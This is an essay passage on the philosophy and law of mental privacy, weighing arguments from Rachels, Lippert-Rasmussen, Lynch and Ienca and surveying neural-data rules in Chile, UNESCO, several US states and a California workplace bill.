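The case for a right to mental privacy is stronger if the right protects something important. Philosophers have tried to identify what it protects by imagining a world in which everyone can read everyone else's mind. James Rachels argued in 1975 that privacy matters partly because people maintain different kinds of relationship by controlling who knows what about them. A woman might tell her best friend that she is thinking of leaving her husband, but tell her boss only that she had a quiet weekend. If both could read her mind, it seems she would have nothing left to confide to her friend.

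Lippert-Rasmussen (2017), in *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity*, argues that intimacy could survive the loss of brain privacy. A man's friend and his taxi driver might both know about his unusual sexual fantasies, but he might acknowledge only to his friend that he knows she knows. The two friends could then talk about the fantasies. He and the driver would both act as though the subject did not exist, and social norms would discourage the driver from mentioning it. Intimacy would depend on what people were willing to treat as common knowledge, which requires each person to know that the other knows and to signal that they may discuss it.

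People already do this to some extent. An entire office may know that a colleague is getting divorced, though only two or three people feel free to ask her about it. Jeffrey Reiman's work also suggests that information matters less to intimacy than Rachels thought. Patients tell psychoanalysts things they tell nobody else, but this doesn't make the relationship intimate in the way a friendship is.

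Even so, people in a transparent world would lose control over when to reveal their feelings, though they could still choose when to discuss them. Someone who is falling in love may want to wait a month before saying so, and may want the other person to learn it from her. Katharina Hadjimatheou raised another problem, which Lippert-Rasmussen takes seriously. Exhausted parents sometimes have thoughts about their children that would hurt the children badly, and rules about what is polite to discuss would not help a five-year-old who could read those thoughts. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the argument could be limited to adults, or that people may romanticise children if they think intimacy with them could not survive being transparent to them.

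### An authentic inner life

Another fear is that people would start to censor their thoughts if they knew others could see them. A man who was ashamed of envying his brother would try to suppress the envy, and would eventually have only the thoughts he was willing to show. The same would happen if he only thought someone might be watching, as with the prisoners in Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, who could never tell whether a guard was looking.

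Lippert-Rasmussen answers that shame depends partly on how people compare with those around them. If everyone could see that everyone else was sometimes petty, lustful or envious, nobody would stand out, and being seen by others would be much less oppressive. This is plausible for thoughts that most people have. The man, for example, might be relieved to discover that his brother envied him too.

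The claim that people would have less need for mental privacy if everyone could read everyone else's mind is much less plausible for thoughts that few people have. Someone who was losing her faith in a devout village would stand out more if her neighbours could see that one another's faith was intact. She might also suffer for her doubts, so she would have a reason to hide them even if she wasn't ashamed of them. *Philosophical foundation of the right to mental integrity* (Lavazza and Giorgi, 2023) describes a prisoner whose captors force him to convert to their religion. He professes the new faith but secretly keeps the old one. With an fMRI scanner and software trained on other captives, his captors could check whether he was sincere and punish him if he wasn't. Being able to read their minds as well would be little comfort to him.

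People also need room for thoughts they haven't accepted, such as the "I'm leaving you" that the man silently rehearsed. If his wife reacted to every rehearsal, he would have to defend ideas he was only trying out, and might stop trying them out. If everyone's thoughts were visible, people might eventually learn to take each other's passing thoughts less seriously, but it is hard to be confident that they would.

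The transparent world also differs from the one that decoders are likely to bring about, in which an employer might read the minds of employees who could not read his. Lippert-Rasmussen regards this imbalance of power as a separate objection, which a person could make without objecting to the loss of privacy itself. He is right, but an argument about universal transparency therefore does little to reassure people whose minds only their employer or government can read.

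Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that brain reading poses no distinct threat, because other people can already read minds to some degree and because minds extend beyond brains. But if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, that seems to be a reason to protect the notebook too, rather than to leave his brain unprotected.

### Lynch's telepath

Michael Lynch makes a more ambitious claim, that a capacity for privacy is necessary for being an autonomous person. In a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Another Perspective on the Value of Privacy* (2013), Lynch imagines using telepathy to read all of another person's conscious and unconscious thoughts and feelings, in as much detail as she knows them herself. She has no control over this, and he takes her thoughts without her sharing them.

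A telepath would have immense power over a woman whose thoughts he could read. He would know what frightened her and what made her act, so he could largely control what she did. Lynch thinks the damage would go further and that, from the telepath's point of view, "your existence as a distinct person would begin to shrink." The relationship would be so one-sided that she might come to seem like an object to manipulate, with nothing subjective about her.

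Lynch claims only that the woman whose mind is read would seem less of a person to the telepath. She would still have her own thoughts and make her own decisions, and knowing them might lead him to see her as more of a person. Readers of a novel may know a character's every thought without coming to regard her as an object. The example also doesn't show that privacy is necessary for personhood. If two people could read each other's minds completely, it would be strange to conclude that neither was a person.

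The example is much better evidence of what is wrong with taking thoughts. A wife who tells her husband everything may be as transparent to him as the woman is to the telepath, but she has chosen to be, and she can stop. The telepath's victim has lost that choice, and he can use what he learns against her. This doesn't answer Ryberg by itself, since he already grants that people have a strong interest in concealment, but it helps explain why the difference between being shown a thought and taking it should matter so much.

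### Narrow and broad mental privacy

The argument so far has concerned thoughts and feelings that a person has at a particular moment. Brain data can also reveal things that are not thoughts, such as a high risk of dementia. Ienca therefore distinguishes between narrow and broad mental privacy, borrowing the labels from Noam Chomsky and colleagues, who used them for two senses of the human faculty of language.

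Narrow mental privacy concerns the decoding of occurrent mental states, while broad mental privacy also concerns statistical inferences about a person's traits, risks and dispositions. If an insurer calculated from a woman's EEG that she was likely to become depressed, it would threaten her broad mental privacy without decoding any of her thoughts. The insurer could make this inference even if she was not depressed and was not thinking about anything in particular during the recording.

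Ienca thinks that decoding a person's thoughts without permission and drawing a broad inference about them involve different wrongs. Decoding is objectionable largely because of the access itself, whatever anyone does afterwards. A broad inference is objectionable because it contributes to a profile that others can use to sort people, set their prices or exclude them. The insurer wrongs the woman when it raises her premium, and would have wronged her in much the same way if it had used her genetic data or shopping history.

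The remedies differ too. For narrow mental privacy, Ienca recommends something like informed consent tied to a particular purpose, which is easier to justify when a signal shows that the person means to communicate. Such consent gives less protection against broad inferences, because a person rarely knows what someone might later infer from her data. For these, Ienca recommends rules like those of data-protection law. Data holders should use the data only for the purpose they collected it for, draw only inferences that are necessary and proportionate to that purpose, and be subject to independent oversight.

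The user of a speech implant may be happy for it to decode every sentence she tries to say. Over several years, its recordings of her brain activity could also show that her disease was getting worse or that a drug had stopped working. Her consent to the decoding doesn't settle whether the manufacturer may look for such changes, let alone sell what it finds.

The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than Ienca suggests. Ienca counts monitoring a worker's fatigue or attention as a broad inference, but being tired or bored at a particular moment is an occurrent state. If a headset reported that state to her manager, the worker could object both to the access and to how he used the information. Researchers can also infer traits from occurrent states, as Ponseti and colleagues did, so one reading can involve both wrongs.

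The distinction still helps in responding to Ryberg. People infer one another's traits all the time, and nobody has a right not to be judged impatient by her friends. The complaint about a broad inference is mainly about how it is used, so it doesn't require inference itself to be wrong. The complaint also has no special connection with the brain. *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* cites research by Kosinski and colleagues, who predicted people's sexual orientation, religious and political views and personality traits from their Facebook Likes.

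Ienca treats both kinds of right as relative, meaning that other interests can sometimes outweigh them. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe has argued for an absolute right, under which nobody could probe a person's mind against her will, even with a court order. In an earlier talk published by the University of Oxford, Ienca left the question open. Suppose a kidnapper refuses to say where he has hidden a child, and a decoder could reveal the location. An absolute right would forbid using the decoder without his consent, even if the child died. Few moral rights are that strong, but a rule without exceptions would be harder for a government to abuse.

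### Mental integrity and cognitive liberty

Some philosophers include mental privacy in a wider right. Lavazza and Giorgi define mental integrity as the protection of mental and brain states that are central to a person's identity, autonomy and worth, and they count unauthorised observation of those states as interference. This definition fits the case of the prisoner, whose captors read his mind to change it, but it can obscure the difference between reading a mind and altering it. A device that put the woman's words into her husband's head would interfere with his mind without revealing anything about it.

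Nita Farahany has made the term "cognitive liberty" prominent. Ienca describes it as a right to self-determination over one's mental life, which protects people mainly from manipulation, coercion and unauthorised changes to their thinking. Mental privacy protects them from exposure, so a passive decoder could violate it without changing their thinking.

None of these rights is quite a right to be believed. *Minding Rights* lists the power to access people's mental states and the power to override their reports of those states as separate powers. A hospital could respect a patient's privacy by scanning her only with her permission, and still disregard what she said about her pain.

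### What the law protects in late 2026

Laws on neurotechnology can protect brain data, the mental content someone might infer from it, or a person's standing to be believed about her own mind. They have mostly focused on data.

Since a 2021 amendment, Article 19 of Chile's constitution has required the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Decoded thoughts are such information, so the article apparently covers mental content as well as data. It doesn't give a person's account of her own mind priority over a decoder's output.

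In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment to a consumer product. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored recordings of his brain activity on its servers. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling protects data whether or not anyone has decoded it, since the court did not have to decide whether Emotiv had learned anything about Girardi's thoughts.

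A separate Chilean bill went further. As Wajnerman Paz explains in *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?*, it would treat neural data like organic tissue, so that people could donate it with explicit consent but nobody could trade it. The analogy is doubtful because someone who gives away a kidney no longer has it, whereas a company can copy a brain recording many times and the person loses only control over what it reveals. *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* also rejects the comparison, though it accepts that neural data has unique features.

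In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which Smedley (2025) calls the first global framework of its kind. It is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*). According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026), its protections extend to neural data and to information that could reveal mental states. They therefore cover mental content as well as data, and could apply to a company that inferred someone's mood from her voice. Limiting access to such information does not require anyone to accept her own account of how she feels.

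The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos, 2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case. Several states have passed their own laws on neural data, which Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* describes as consumer data generated from nervous system activity. Colorado and California did so first, in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

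These laws protect data, so their reach depends on how they define it. Colorado's 2024 law covers neural data only if someone uses it, or means to use it, to identify a person. A company that already knew a customer's name might decode her mood without needing the data to identify her. California's law of the same year has no such condition, but its definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. If one company detected a woman's sadness from her brain activity and another from her typing, only the first would have handled neural data, though both would have learned the same thing about her. For this reason, Ienca argued in the University of Oxford talk that regulators should consider what a company infers about people's minds as well as the kind of data it starts from.

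California has also sought to regulate the use of neural data in the workplace. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies, lawmakers and unions have been competing to influence the rules. According to the Russian news agency APN (2026), a bill called AB 1883 would, as of August, stop employers from using AI surveillance to recognise or predict workers' emotions, and from collecting their neural data except for safety and some special purposes, such as defence and aviation. Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) later described California as breaking new ground in regulating the collection of neural data in AI workplace surveillance.

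The bill protects mental content through its rule about emotions and data through its rule about neural data. A manager could still conclude from a worker's behaviour that she was unhappy, so the bill allows everyday mind reading, as Ryberg would want. It would also give her some indirect help in being believed. If she said that she was not too tired to work, her manager could not use an emotion detector to argue with her about her mood, and could use a reading of her brain only if an exception applied. But if an exception did apply, as it might for a pilot, these rules would not specify how much weight he should give her word.
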